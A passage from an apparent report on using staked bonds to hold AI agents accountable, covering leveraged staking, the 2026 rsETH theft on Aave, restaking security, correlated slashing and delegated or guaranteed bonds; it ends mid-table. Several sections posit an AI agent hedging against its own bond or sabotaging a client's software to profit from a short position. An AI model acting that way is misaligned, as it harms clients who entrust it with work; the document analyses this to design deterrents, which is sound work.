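A borrower can stake the proceeds of a loan and borrow against the new stake. At a loan-to-value ratio of 75%, a borrower that starts by staking 100 of its own money can borrow 75, then 56, then 42, and so on. Its total stake approaches 100/(1 − 0.75) = 400, of which 300 is borrowed. If the loans are non-recourse, the borrower can lose at most its original 100, or a quarter of the stake it controls.

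Small penalties still fall entirely on the borrower. Most networks in the survey by Alston and colleagues take about 5% of the stake for signing conflicting blocks. On a stake of 400, that would be 20, which the borrower's 100 covers. At a loan-to-value ratio of 95%, however, 100 can support a stake of 2,000, and a 5% penalty would use up the borrower's entire 100. Lenders would bear any loss beyond that.

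Xiong and colleagues searched 963 days of Ethereum records, up to August 2023, for this practice. They looked for addresses that got stETH by staking ether with Lido or buying it on the exchange Curve, deposited it on Aave, borrowed ether against it and used a matching amount to get more stETH. Of the 743 addresses that borrowed ether against stETH, they classified 442 as leveraged stakers. These addresses put a total of 537,123 ETH, worth $877 million, through the process.

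Most of them were cautious. About two-thirds completed only one loop, and more than 90% ended up with less than four times their initial investment. But twelve addresses that staked directly with Lido completed more than eight loops each and accounted for about 35% of all the ether in that group. One of the large borrowers turned 5,000 ETH into a position of 16,146 ETH.

Among the 289 addresses that had repaid their loans and withdrawn their collateral, 81.7% earned more than they would have from ordinary staking. That figure probably overstates the strategy's success, because it covers only borrowers who managed to close their positions.

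Newer figures show some borrowers with much thinner cushions. On 9 November 2026, borrowers on Aave owed $256.6 million of ether against $279.4 million of StakeWise's osETH token, according to EconoTimes' *LlamaRisk Proposes Aave Freezes Affecting $538.6 Million in Collateral* (2026). Their debt was therefore about 92% of their collateral, leaving a cushion of about 8%. For Rocket Pool's rETH, EconoTimes' *Rocket Pool Seeks a Separate Aave Risk Review for rETH Token* (2026) gives $35.4 million of debt, mostly in dollar-pegged tokens, against $81.8 million of collateral in 317 positions. The osETH borrowers' high ratio of ether debt is what one would expect if they were staking the borrowed ether again, whereas the rETH borrowers seem mostly to have wanted dollars.

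Few of these borrowers run validators, so the data show how heavily people will borrow against a stake when a lender allows it, but not whether that borrowing leads to misconduct. An AI agent that borrowed against its own bond would control both the loan and the behavior that puts the bond at risk.

### When the loss reaches lenders

Aave protects its lenders through liquidation. If a borrower's collateral falls too close to the value of the debt, anyone can repay some or all of the debt and take collateral in return, plus a bonus. For much of the period that Xiong and colleagues studied, borrowers could borrow up to 69% of the value of their stETH and faced liquidation when the debt reached 81% of that value. The token could lose nearly 15% of its value before someone who had borrowed the maximum faced liquidation.

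Liquidators usually sell the collateral they seize, which can push the price down and endanger other borrowers. Borrowers who repay early add to the selling. In the ten days after the Terra blockchain began to collapse in May 2022, 18 leveraged stakers repaid about 136,000 ETH of debt.

Xiong and colleagues simulated a worse crash, starting with a sale of 170,000 stETH that lowered the price to about 0.91 ETH. Without leverage, liquidations totaled about 28,000 ETH and the price settled at 0.84 ETH. With leverage, liquidations reached about 497,000 ETH and the price fell to 0.01 ETH. Of the 442 ordinary borrowers, 75 lost their positions when they were alone in the market, and 440 did when leveraged stakers were also present.

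The final price is hard to believe because the simulation sends every sale through a single Curve pool and includes no traders who buy cheap stETH and redeem it at full value, as they have been able to do since 2023. The simulation also assumes that liquidators always repay the debts, so it does not estimate lenders' losses.

A theft in April 2026 provided a real test. The restaking service Kelp issues a liquid restaking token, rsETH, and locks some of it on Ethereum to back copies on other blockchains. On 18 April, hackers forged a transfer message and took 116,500 of the locked tokens. According to Aave's *rsETH Incident Report (April 20, 2026)* (2026), they deposited 89,567 of them, valued at $221 million, on Aave and borrowed about $193 million, nearly all of it in ether. They had no reason to repay, because the collateral had cost them nothing and Aave could not take back what they had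 borrowed.

The theft left 112,204 rsETH without backing. Aave estimated the consequences for its lenders under two assumptions about how Kelp would share out the loss:

| | All rsETH holders share the loss | Only holders on other blockchains bear it |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the value of affected rsETH | 15% | 74% |
| Debt that collateral would not cover | $123.7 million | $230.1 million |
| Worst-hit pool of ether | Mantle, 10% short | Mantle, 71% short |

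Many other borrowers had pledged rsETH for loans of up to 95% of its value. A borrower at that limit had 5 of its own money at risk for each 100 of collateral. A 15% fall in rsETH's value would use up the 5 and leave lenders to bear the other 10, just as a slashing of the same size would.

Delphi Digital describes a run on Aave in which some depositors withdrew whatever ether was left, while others used their trapped ether as collateral to borrow dollar-pegged tokens. Within hours, borrowers had taken everything in the main ether and dollar pools, and the value held on Aave fell from $26 billion to $14 billion. Cipolaro (2026) points out in *The Butterfly Effect Comes to DeFi* that Aave has no way to recall a loan, so many lenders could not get their money back even if they had never used rsETH. Lending services that kept each type of collateral in a separate market fared better. Morpho,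 which does this, had only about $1 million at risk, according to its chief executive in The Defiant (2026).

Aave pays members of its backstop fund to stake ether, which they can lose if a pool on Ethereum has too little to repay its lenders. Within two days, even these members had given notice to withdraw about 80% of the stake. A 20-day notice period kept the money in place, which illustrates why bonds need one.

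Outsiders eventually covered much of the shortfall. The Block's *Aave liquidates Kelp DAO attacker's remaining rsETH positions* reports that contributions to a rescue fund exceeded $320 million, and Goverland (2026) lists Lido and ether.fi among the early donors. Authorities on the Arbitrum blockchain froze another 30,766 ETH held by the hackers. Aave's members voted to liquidate the hackers' loans without drawing on the backstop fund. Crowdfund Insider's *DeFi Protocol Aave Reinstates WETH Borrowing Capacity Across Key Markets* describes the later return to normal lending.

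The confirmed harm to lenders was mainly the loss of access to their money. Donors prevented much of the projected loss with a $320 million rescue, which lenders to AI agents should not count on. The cause was a stolen token rather than a slashed validator, but the lenders were exposed because, as in the simple example, the borrower could walk away from a loan larger than the value of the collateral.

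### Loans from the staking protocol itself

Some of these problems arise because outside lenders cannot control the stake. Chitra and Evans study the alternative, in which the blockchain itself lends to validators and adjusts a loan's terms when it slashes the borrower. In the earlier example of a 750-token loan against a stake of 1,000, the validator defaults if its stake falls below 750, and the network destroys the remaining stake.

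Before that point, the validator has to return more than it borrowed to recover its stake, and how much more depends on how much of the 250-token cushion is left. With one of the simplest price curves in the paper, the amount owed is the original loan divided by the remaining share of the cushion. A slash of 50 tokens leaves 80% of the cushion, so the validator must return 750/0.8, or about 938 tokens, to recover 950. If the borrowed tokens still trade at par, the slash has cost it about 238 tokens instead of 50. After a slightly larger slash, it would do better to keep the 750 tokens and abandon the stake.

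A steep curve therefore restores some deterrence for small offenses, but it punishes an honest mistake almost as harshly as an attack. It cannot raise the maximum loss above 250, because the validator already has the borrowed tokens.

Chitra and Evans simulated validators who divide their money between staking, borrowing from the network and lending elsewhere. Validators mostly staked when the curve was steep enough and slashing was infrequent. Past a sharp threshold, a flatter curve or more frequent slashing led them to borrow heavily instead, and many defaulted. In the worst cases, defaults destroyed the entire supply of tokens. Heavy borrowing occurred under a narrower range of conditions when each slash took 35% of the stake than when it took 5%, because the greater risk of default deterred validators.

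They suggest setting the terms just on the safe side of the boundary, so that validators borrow from the network instead of withdrawing their stake to lend it elsewhere. That seems risky, because the boundary's exact position depends on the slashing rate, which a designer can only estimate in advance.

More surprisingly, the paper finds that these loans can make the distribution of stake more equal. Proof-of-stake rewards tend to favor those who already have a lot. In the simulations, when borrowing and slashing were both common, large validators also borrowed and defaulted, and everyone else's share of the remaining stake grew. But the same process destroyed a large part of the money supply and lowered validators' returns.

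The model assigns each validator a fixed probability of being slashed, however much it has borrowed, so it cannot show whether borrowing tempts validators to misbehave. "Safe" here means that most loans stay solvent. The lending arrangement is the useful part for AI agents, because a bond contract that makes the loan records exactly how much the agent has borrowed and can count only the rest of the bond as a deterrent.

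### Profiting from the loss

A loan can only reduce an agent's loss, but a short position can turn it into a gain because it pays out when a price falls. Suppose an agent has a $4,000 claim on its own bond and has also shorted $6,000 of claims on that bond. If it forfeits the bond, it loses $4,000 and collects $6,000 from whoever took the other side. Its retained exposure is minus $2,000, so it would gain from being caught even if it had stolen nothing.

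Yang and colleagues examine whether such bets could pay in liquid staking. If a pool's poor performance lowers the price of its token, someone who can make the pool perform badly could profit by betting against the token. In 1,000 days of data up to June 2025, they found that a pool's returns were positively correlated with later changes in its token's price. They looked 180 days ahead, and the results were similar at 60 and 90 days. In their simulations, short positions on the tokens of Coinbase, ether.fi and Rocket Pool made money more than half the time.

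Those results assume that prices will respond to deliberate damage as they did to ordinary variation, which a correlation cannot establish. The direct effect is small. If a pool that normally earns 3% a year lost a tenth of its rewards for six months, each token would be worth only about 0.15% less, and the cost of keeping the bet open could easily exceed that. Most of the profit would have to come from investors reacting to more than the lost rewards. Even a bet that wins more than half the time can lose money overall if its losses are larger than its gains.

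Pooling makes such bets less attractive to a small operator. In the earlier example, misconduct by an operator with 1% of a pool reduced the ether behind each token by about 0.3%, so a $1 million short position would gain about $3,000. Claims on a single agent's bond would lose much more of their value, but hardly anyone would bet on an agent's honesty when the agent itself is betting against it.

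A more realistic danger is that the agent bets against its client. An agent that maintains a company's software could damage it and profit from a fall in the company's shares. The agent's gain would then depend on the size of its bet, which may have little to do with the value the client entrusted to the agent. If the agent could make $50,000 this way and had a 50% chance of being caught, the bond would have to be at least $100,000 to deter it, even if the job involved only $10,000 of the client's money.

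## Pledging the same stake to several commitments

Borrowing and hedging weaken a bond by moving part of the loss to someone else. Restaking can weaken it even when the operator bears the whole loss, because the same stake backs several jobs and the operator can lose it only once.

Suppose an operator pledges the same stake of 100 to three jobs and could gain 40 by cheating on each. Watchers catch all cheating, and the operator then loses its whole stake. Cheating on one or two jobs would gain at most 80, which is less than the stake, but cheating on all three would gain 120 and leave the operator 20 better off. Each client sees collateral worth two and a half times what it has at risk, but the stake is too small to cover all three jobs together.

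### When a restaking network is secure

In a real network, many operators pledge stake to many services, and an attack on one service may take several operators. Durvasula and Roughgarden (2024), in *Robust Restaking Networks*, give a condition for the network as a whole. Each service has a prize, which is what attackers would gain by corrupting it, and a threshold, which is the share of the stake pledged to it that attackers must control. A group of operators *B* can attack a set of services *A* if it meets the threshold of every service in the set. The network is secure if, for every such pair,

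π(*A*) ≤ σ(*B*),

where π(*A*) is the total prize of the services and σ(*B*) is the total stake of the operators. The condition assumes that attackers lose everything they have staked.

The threshold, meaning the share of the stake that an attack needs, matters as much as the amounts. Suppose three operators each pledge a stake of 100 to the same three jobs, and an attack would gain 120. If the attack needs half of the total stake, two operators have to join, and they would lose 200. If it needs a third, one operator can attack alone, lose 100 and come out 20 ahead. Most AI agents work on a job alone, so they are in the same position as the single operator. Thresholds would matter for a panel of agents that votes on whether work is acceptable.

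Checking a large network for profitable attacks is difficult because the number of possible attacks grows very quickly as services and operators join. Bar-Zur and Eyal (2025) prove in *Elastic Restaking Networks* that finding a profitable attack is NP-complete, so there is almost certainly no method that is fast for every network.

The white paper of EigenLayer, the restaking service on Ethereum, gives a quick test of whether a network is secure. A service on its own would need stake equal to its prize divided by its threshold. The test divides that requirement among the service's operators in proportion to their stakes, then adds up each operator's shares across all its services. If no operator's total exceeds its stake, the network is secure, though some networks that fail the test are secure too. In the example with three operators, each operator's total is 80 when the threshold is a half,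 so the network passes, and 120 when the threshold is a third, so it fails.

### How a small loss can spread

A network that is only just secure can collapse after a small accident. Suppose the single operator raises its stake to 130, so that cheating on all three jobs is no longer profitable. If a software fault then costs it 15, about 12% of its stake, it has 115 left and would again gain by cheating on all three, which puts the rest of the stake in danger too.

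Durvasula and Roughgarden measure the safety margin by the network's slack, *c*. A network has slack *c* if every group of operators that can attack a set of services has at least 1 + *c* times the total prize at stake. If an accident then destroys a share *L* of all the stake in the network, the total loss, including any attacks that follow, stays below

(1 + 1/*c*)*L*.

With a slack of 0.25, an initial loss of 1% can therefore grow to at most 5%.

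To prove this, suppose that operators *D* lose their stake in an accident and that operators *B* then profit from attacking some services. The prize must be larger than *B*'s stake. But *B* and *D* together could have attacked the same services before the accident, so their combined stake was at least (1 + *c*) times the prize. It was therefore more than (1 + *c*) times *B*'s stake, so *D* had more than *c* times as much stake as *B*. If *c* is 0.25, *B*'s stake was less than four times the stake lost in the accident. The result also covers a chain of attacks, because the same operators could have profited from carrying out the whole chain as one attack.

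The single operator illustrates the worst case. With a stake of 150 against a total prize of 120, its slack is 0.25. It can lose up to 30, or 20% of its stake, before cheating becomes profitable. If it loses any more, it has reason to cheat on all three jobs and forfeit the rest, so an initial loss just over 30 grows to 150, about five times as much. Durvasula and Roughgarden prove that losses can come arbitrarily close to their limit at any level of slack. Without slack, even a tiny accident can lead to the loss of all stake, including in networks that pass EigenLayer's test.

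*How much should you pay for restaking security?* (Chitra and Pai, 2024) gives an example of a longer chain. Twelve operators, each with one unit of stake, secure six overlapping services, and a service can be corrupted only if all of its operators take part. When one operator drops out, the remaining operators at one of its services have a combined stake no larger than the prize for corrupting that service, so they attack it and lose their stakes. Their loss leaves the next service exposed in the same way. After four attacks, none of the twelve has any stake left.

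A client will rarely know the slack of a whole network, and in general it cannot protect itself by checking only its own operators. In one of Durvasula and Roughgarden's examples, a service with a prize of 1 has an operator with a stake of 100 that works for nobody else. That operator could still team up with another, whose stake is 1, to attack both this service and a service elsewhere with a prize of 101. They would gain 102 and lose their combined stake of 101.

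That attack is rather contrived, because the small operator could have attacked the other service alone and kept a profit of 100. If attackers never take on partners who reduce their profit, a service can get the same guarantee for the stake that backs it exclusively, provided it has enough slack to withstand an attack by all the operators it shares with outsiders, whether or not they would profit. A cautious client of an AI agent could likewise ignore any part of the bond that also backs other clients' jobs.

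### Rewards that discourage overlap

Protecting a network through slack alone can be very expensive. Chitra and Pai describe a case in which a service with a prize of 1 shares a network with a service whose prize is 1,000. The small service may need about 1,000 times as much stake as it would on its own. They examine whether the rewards that services pay operators could provide a cheaper defense.

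In their model, attacking more services at once brings diminishing returns. One formula for the combined prize is

(π₁^*p* + π₂^*p* + ...)^(1/*p*),

where π₁, π₂ and so on are the prizes of the individual services. If *p* is 1, the prizes simply add up. If *p* is 2, three prizes of 40 are worth only about 69 together, and a stake of 100 deters the attack after all. The stake is enough for any *p* above roughly 1.2.

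Operators in the model also move to whichever services pay best. When an attack removes some of a service's operators, the others divide the same reward among fewer people, which attracts new operators. Their stake can make the next attack impossible. Services also pay less to operators who add to the overlap, meaning the stake that two services have in common. If rewards are high enough, a chain stops after the first attack, and the total loss is at most

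*L* + *C*/*S*^(1 − 1/*p*),

where *S* is the number of services and *C* is a constant. With *p* at 2, a network with four times as many services has half as much additional loss.

Rewards must also grow with the network. In a network of 100 services with *p* at 2, one condition in the proof requires each service to pay total rewards of at least 21 times what it costs a single operator to run the service. This assumes that all operators have equal stakes and that the largest prize equals one operator's stake.

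It is reasonable to assume diminishing returns for an attacker who has to buy stake, since each purchase raises the price of the next. The assumption is weaker for an AI agent that already controls its clients' money, because emptying three wallets is hardly more difficult than emptying one. Bar-Zur and Eyal also doubt that honest operators could always move in time, as an attacker might congest the blockchain or censor their transactions. Someone designing a bond for an AI agent should therefore add up the full gains from attacking every commitment the stake backs.

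### Pledging part of the stake to each job

Bar-Zur and Eyal propose elastic restaking, a middle ground between dividing a stake among services and pledging all of it to each one. An operator pledges a chosen amount to each service, and the pledges may add up to more than its total stake. If one service slashes the amount pledged to it, the remaining stake covers the other pledges as far as it can.

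How much overlap is best depends on what could go wrong. An outsider may bribe operators to attack, and a service may slash honest operators because of a bug or bad intentions. Suppose the operator now has a stake of 135, still faces three jobs with a prize of 40 each, and loses whatever it has pledged to any job on which it cheats:

| Pledge to each job | Bribe at which cheating breaks even | Stake left after one faulty service slashes its pledge | Break-even bribe after that |
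|---|---|---|---|
| 45 (no overlap) | 5 | 90 | 5 |
| 50 (some overlap) | 10 | 85 | 5 |
| 135 (full overlap) | 15 | 0 | 0 |

Without overlap, a briber has to pay only 5, the difference between a pledge of 45 and a prize of 40. With full overlap, an operator that cheats on any job loses its whole stake, so the cheapest attack is on all three jobs at once and takes a bribe of 15. But a single faulty service can then wipe out the entire stake. Pledging 50 to each job raises the bribe needed before any fault from 5 to 10, and after a fault the operator is no easier to bribe than if it had divided its stake.

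Bar-Zur and Eyal find the same pattern in a simulated network of 15 operators and 15 services. No overlap works best against faulty services, more overlap works better against bribery, and an intermediate amount is best when both are possible. They then add a blockchain such as Ethereum, to which every operator pledges its whole stake. In one case, the combined network needs 7.4 units of stake per operator, compared with 7.8 if the blockchain and the services use separate stake. This saving of about 5% assumes that faulty services make up at most a third of the network and that the briber has a budget of 2.

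A saving of 5% is small, given that the appeal of restaking is using the same capital to back several commitments. Without bribes or faults, overlap often saves nothing. The single operator needs a stake of more than 120 whether it divides the stake or shares it. In networks of 10 to 12 operators, Bar-Zur and Eyal found that the stake needed for deterrence was the same at every level of overlap whenever an attack required a whole number of operators.

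### Accidents that hit several jobs at once

Restaking also affects how much honest operators can lose by accident. Zhang, Cho and Marmolejo-Cossío (2026), in *Collateral Architecture and Correlated Slashing in Liquid Restaking*, model pools of stake that back several services, each of which may slash them because of a software fault or an outage. If every service has the same chance *e* of slashing and takes the same share *g* of its pledge, the variance of the total claim on a pool is

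*g*²*e*(1 − *e*)*P*²(ρ + (1 − ρ)*H*).

Here *P* is the sum of all pledges, which can exceed the stake if pledges overlap. The correlation ρ is 0 if slashing at one service is unrelated to slashing at another, and 1 if they always happen together. *H* measures how concentrated the pledges are. It is 1 if they all go to one service and one-third if spread evenly over three.

Suppose a pool has a stake of 100, each service has a 2% chance of slashing 10% of its pledge, and the correlation is 0.3:

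| | All pledged to one service | Divided evenly among three | Pledged in full to all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total pledges | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| Average loss | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Variance | 1.96 | 1.05 | 9.41 |
| Standard deviation | 1.40 | 1.02 | 3.07 |

Dividing the stake nearly halves the variance, because the three services rarely slash at the same time. Pledging the whole stake to all three services makes the variance nine times as large as dividing it, whatever the correlation, because each pledge is three times as large and the variance grows with the square of the pledge. With ten services, the variance would be 100 times as large.

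Pledging the full stake to each of three services has the same effect as tripling the divided position, so the average loss and the standard deviation also triple. An investor might accept this if rewards tripled too, but each service in the model pays a fixed total reward, which pools share in proportion to their pledges. When every pool pledges more, part of each pool's gain comes out of the other pools' rewards.

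Zhang and colleagues simulated four pools and twelve services, gradually raising the limit on a pool's total pledges from one to twelve times its capital. In the setting where failures were most likely to have a common cause, rewards rose by a factor of 2.47, while the average loss in the worst 1% of outcomes rose by a factor of 3.77. The pools stopped at about four times their capital, even when the limit was much higher. When failures were nearly independent, rewards tripled and the worst losses rose by a factor of 4.6. In both settings, the worst losses relative to rewards rose by about half.

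The simulation's inputs are invented, so these figures are not forecasts for any real network. The losses also include claims that exceed a pool's stake. In practice the pool could not pay those claims, and the services would bear the shortfall.

Competition made pools take more risk. With total capital fixed at four units, four competing pools pledged 7.8 units, compared with 6.4 under a planner who did not count rewards that pools took from one another. Ignoring correlation also led pools to take too much risk, but the effect was modest. In a test with a single pool and a strong common cause of failure, ignoring correlation raised the variance by 6.3%. Estimating correlations from only 250 observations could lead to worse choices than assuming there were none, so Zhang and colleagues recommend testing a range of scenarios when slashing is rare.

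Correlation is probably higher for an AI agent that does all three jobs itself, because one flaw in its language model could ruin all three. If ρ is close to 1, dividing the bond does little to reduce the variance, but it still prevents the claims from exceeding the bond. Separate agents can also fail together if they use the same model or cloud provider.

### EigenLayer's move to unique stake

EigenLayer originally planned to let operators pledge their whole stake to every service they joined. Chitra and Pai report that restaking attracted more than $20 billion in 2024, when EigenLayer's services could not yet slash anyone. Critics worried that a single faulty service could endanger both EigenLayer and Ethereum. Bar-Zur and Eyal suggest this worry may be why EigenLayer proposed unique stake in 2024.

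Under unique stake, an operator assigns fractions of its stake to operator sets, which are groups that a service creates for particular tasks. The fractions cannot add up to more than the whole, and only the service that created a set can slash the stake assigned to it. Eigen Labs, the company behind EigenLayer, announced slashing on a test network in December 2024, according to EigenCloud's *Intro to Slashing on EigenLayer*. Slashing went live on the main network on 17 April 2025, the date set in Eigen Labs' *Slashing Update for AVSs Mainnet Launch*. Services could then set their own rules and burn the stake of operators who broke them, as EigenCloud's *Slashing Goes Live on Mainnet* explains.

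Few operators faced penalties right away, because slashing was optional. The Defiant's *EigenLayer Activates Mainnet Slashing on April 17* (2025) counted more than 190 services and 80,000 stakers on EigenLayer when slashing launched. Puffer Finance's *EigenLayer Slashing Goes Live!* (2025) reported that none of the services its liquid restaking protocol supported had slashing enabled by default, and that Puffer had told its operators not to opt in yet. A client therefore has to check how much stake a service can slash, which may be much less than the total that operators have deposited.

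Unique stake makes that check easy. In the opening example, the operator could pledge only about 33 to each of the three jobs, and each client would see that this is less than the prize of 40. The operator could pledge 50 to each of two jobs, but it would need more capital for a third. Recourse's rule that a bond must cover an agent's total open exposure has a similar effect.

Separate bonds are clearer, but they may require the operator to lock up more capital. Suppose watchers catch each theft only half the time. With a separate bond for each job, the operator needs 80 per job, or 240 in total. If it shares one bond across three jobs and forfeits all of it for any theft, about 137 is enough, because an operator that cheats on all three has an 87.5% chance of getting caught at least once. If these amounts are in dollars, locking them up for 13 weeks would cost the 40% agent $24 with separate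 bonds and about $14 with the shared one.

The saving depends on the watchers succeeding or failing independently. If one watcher checks all three jobs and catches either every theft or none, the shared bond must also be 240. Sharing saves the most when an agent can't cheat several clients at once, for example because each client checks the work before the next one hands over money. A single bond of 80 would then cover all three jobs, though a client might still want separate collateral in case the agent loses the shared bond by mistake.

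EigenLayer also suggested that services consider an operator's total stake as well as the part assigned to them. Bar-Zur and Eyal see little benefit in this, because an attacker can borrow money to inflate the part of its stake that the service cannot slash. Unique stake prevents overlap only among services, so Ethereum can still slash the same ether for misconduct on its own network. An owner who has borrowed against a restaking token may also have little left to lose.

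### Restaking in late 2026

Restaking has shrunk. TLDR Crypto's *ether.fi Exits EigenLayer, HALO Inference Live, Helius Rings Privacy* (2026) reported in August that EigenLayer's holdings had fallen from $22.06 billion to $5.10 billion. InsideBitcoins' *Restaking protocols by Value Locked* showed that EigenLayer was back up to $6.22 billion on 20 October, of the $9.85 billion held across six protocols. Most of the rest was in Babylon, which uses bitcoin as collateral.

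Basis Desk's *EIGEN Falls 48% as EigenCloud Collateral Drops to $4.52B* (2026) put EigenLayer's collateral at $4.52 billion on 18 November, down 28.5% from four weeks earlier. As with liquid staking, the lower price of ether could account for most of the drop. CoinLab's *Restaking and slashing risks explained* (2026) put the whole restaking sector at $6.81 billion on 25 November.

Ether.fi, the largest business built on EigenLayer, has almost completely left it. The liquid restaking protocol grew quickly in 2024 by combining staking and restaking in one token, weETH. In August 2026, it moved restaking from weETH to a separate token, weETHs, which uses the competing network Symbiotic. The Defiant reported that there were 1.72 million weETH but only 9,136 weETHs, worth about $18 million. Less than 1% of ether.fi's assets remained on EigenLayer. The protocol planned to reduce this to zero by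 the end of September and to remove the last technical links by the end of the year, according to wublock's *Weekly Project Updates*.

The tiny supply of weETHs suggests that few holders cared enough about restaking to opt in, though some may have kept the token they already had out of habit. TLDR Crypto also links the decline of liquid restaking to cuts in incentives. Liquid restaking peaked at $18.3 billion in December 2024, before any service on EigenLayer could slash a restaker, which means much of that money came in when restaking carried little risk of penalties.

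EigenLayer now calls itself EigenCloud. In *Restaking después de la fiebre*, Maldonado (2026) writes that restaking generates hardly any fees. When it announced slashing, EigenLayer promoted its service as a foundation for "verifiable applications", which could include AI agents. Chitra and Pai had already listed AI computing among EigenLayer's live services in August 2024.

For an AI agent, the fees would barely reduce the cost of a bond. EigenCloud's fees were about $24,000 a day on 20 October, an annual rate of roughly 0.14% of its collateral. Even if restakers received all of that, a $4,000 bond would earn about $1.40 over 13 weeks, while locking it up would cost the 40% agent $400.

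## When sponsors, delegators or guarantors supply the stake

An agent can avoid the lock-up cost if someone else posts its bond. The client has the same protection, because the contract holds the same amount of money. But whoever posted the bond bears any loss, so the bond prevents misconduct only if that party can control the agent or pass the loss on to it.

### An owner who funds the agent

The most obvious sponsor is the company or person that runs the agent. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes a system in which a provider promises something specific, for example that its email assistant will write only to people on a list, and deposits a reserve before anyone uses the assistant. Software records what the assistant does, and the provider stores fingerprints of the records on a blockchain. A user who believes the assistant broke the promise posts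 a bond and files a challenge. If a verifier agrees, the contract pays the user from what remains in the reserve. If each payout were $100 and the reserve were $1,000, an eleventh successful claimant would get nothing unless the provider had added money.

The provider, not the assistant, bears the whole loss here. This can still work well because the provider chooses the assistant's software and could block emails to anyone else.

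Suppose an agent might steal $2,000 from a client against its owner's wishes, and watchers catch half of these thefts. With a $4,000 bond, each theft costs the owner $2,000 on average, the same as it costs the client. A safeguard that cuts the chance of theft from 10% to 2% is worth $160 to the owner. With a $1,000 bond it would be worth only $40, and the owner might not bother to add it.

Locking up $4,000 for four weeks costs the owner about $15 if the money comes from savings that earn 5% a year, but about $123 if it comes from a budget that the agent would have invested at 40%.

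The named owner may also have little control over the agent. In an essay, soniafpearson suggests that an agent could pay a person to open an account for it and serve as a financial shield. The bond would then give that person a reason to prevent misconduct but no way to do so.

### Delegators who lend their stake

Many validators stake mainly other people's tokens. Token holders delegate their stake to a validator, which keeps part of the rewards as commission. If the validator breaks the rules, its delegators lose tokens too.

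*"Hiding" the P + epsilon attack with staking delegation*, a post on the Ethereum research forum, explains how delegation changes a validator's incentives. A validator that attacks with its own stake can lose it, whereas one that attacks with delegated stake loses its future commissions and faces any consequences of being publicly identified. The delegators lose the capital, although they had no say in the attack.

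According to the post, competition on fees makes this worse. If delegators choose whoever pays them the most, a dishonest validator can attract them by charging no commission. Honest validators then have to cut their own commissions, which leaves them with less to lose by turning dishonest.

Delegators also have little reason to check a validator. One person's stake rarely makes the difference between a harmless validator and one large enough to attack, and an attacker can hide its size behind several identities. The post compares this to a game of chicken, in which joining early does no harm but joining last can be disastrous. It offers no measurements, and it acknowledges that the largest validators on Ethereum and Cosmos usually have public identities.

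### Why pooled delegation punishes bystanders

Liquid staking adds another difficulty because everyone in a pool holds the same token. Tzinas and Zindros (2023) describe two things that delegators might reasonably want. These are proportional representation, where a delegator's stake goes to the validator they chose, and fair punishment, where delegators lose money only if they chose badly. They present an attack to show that a pool cannot fully guarantee both when some participants are malicious.

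Suppose a pool lets depositors choose their validators and holds 1,000 ETH, including 100 ETH from an attacker. The attacker assigns its deposit to a validator it runs and receives tokens worth 100 ETH. The validator then misbehaves, and the network slashes half of its stake. The pool loses 50 ETH, so every token loses 5% of its value. The attacker loses 5 ETH if it kept its tokens and nothing if it sold them before the slashing. The other depositors lose 45 ETH between them, although they chose honest validators.

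The pool could issue a separate token for each validator, so that only the people who backed the attacker would lose money. But each token would have few buyers, which defeats much of the purpose of liquid staking. Alternatively, the pool could choose the validators itself, as Lido does, but then depositors couldn't choose which validators to back.

Tzinas and Zindros analyze a compromise called exempt delegation, and derive a formula for how much of it balances the two aims if participants are rational. Some of the stake behind each validator has to stay out of the token system. Cosmos SDK's *ADR 061 Liquid Staking* (2022), a design document for software that many blockchains share, sets the limit as

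tokenized stake ≤ exempt stake × exemption factor.

A lower factor requires someone close to the validator to keep more at risk. In the example, a factor of 10 would require 10 ETH of exempt stake behind the attacker's 100 ETH of tokens.

### A bond of one token for every 250

*Add Liquid Staking Module to the Cosmos Hub* (2023), a non-binding proposal, suggested a far higher factor for the Hub, the main blockchain in the Cosmos family. Validators would post one token for every 250 they receive from liquid staking providers. The proposal noted that most validators on the Hub had posted nothing.

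Such a small bond deters very little by itself, especially since the network would slash it at the same rate as any other stake. If the network slashed 5%, the delegators would lose 12.5 of their 250 tokens, and whoever posted the 1-token bond would lose 0.05. If the bond had to absorb losses first, whoever posted it would lose the whole token, which is 20 times as much.

A validator has far more to lose in future commissions than from slashing of its own bond. According to the proposal, 250 delegated tokens bring in about 2.6 tokens of commission a year, assuming a 21% reward rate and a 5% commission. A validator that lost its delegators would therefore give up more than 50 times as much in one year as slashing would take from its bond. But if competition pushed the commission down to 1%, that income would fall to about 0.5 tokens, which is the danger the forum post describes.

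The validator does not have to own the bond. Under the proposal, anyone who delegates to a validator could post it, and if a community member added a token, the validator could withdraw one of its own. The Cosmos SDK design also lets partners and team members supply the exempt stake. Partners may watch the validator closely, but the rule provides no way to distinguish those who do from strangers who post stake for the yield.

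Even this light requirement proved unpopular. In April 2025, token holders on Persistence, another Cosmos-based blockchain, voted to switch it off, with 93% in favor, 7% abstaining and nobody against. According to the proposal, *Disable Validator Bond Factor in LSM Module* (2025), the requirement got in the way when people tried to move, withdraw or liquid-stake their tokens, and the Cosmos Hub had already taken similar action. The requirement inconvenienced ordinary users every day but would have helped only in an attack.

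### Delegated stake for AI agents

Someone who delegates to a single AI agent can avoid paying for other agents' misconduct. Sumanov's *Proposal for the ai16z token design* suggests this kind of delegation for ai16z, a project built around ElizaOS, an open-source framework for AI agents. An agent would join a list of trusted agents once enough ai16z tokens backed it. The tokens could come from the agent itself or from other holders, who would receive tokens in return for the risk. Agents on the list could not deal with agents outside it.

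The project's members could seize the bond of a fraudulent agent, and holders would have to shut the agent down before withdrawing their tokens. That would stop a dishonest developer from removing the bond just before the fraud was discovered.

Each holder would choose an agent and lose money only if that agent misbehaved, so Sumanov can treat delegating to an agent as vouching for it. But an agent backed entirely by other people's tokens would have none of its own at stake. If it misbehaved, it would lose its place on the list and have to pay an entry fee of 10% of a new token's supply to return under a new identity. That fee is worth little if nobody wants the new token. Sumanov proposed the design without a model or a trial.

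### What a guarantee costs

A guarantor posts the bond and charges the agent a premium. To break even, the guarantor needs at least

*B*(*iT* + *z*),

where *B* is the bond, *i* the guarantor's annual cost of capital, *T* the length of the lock in years, and *z* the chance that it loses the bond. This leaves out profit, paperwork and any interest on the bond.

For a $4,000 bond over four weeks, a guarantor with a 6% cost of capital and a 1% expected claim rate needs about $18 for the use of its money and $40 for claims, or $58 in total. An agent that earns 40% a year would give up $123 by posting the bond itself. If the claim rate stays at 1% per job, the comparison depends heavily on how long the job takes:

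| Length of lock | Lock-up cost for the 40% agent | Guarantor's break-even premium |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | $31 | $45 |
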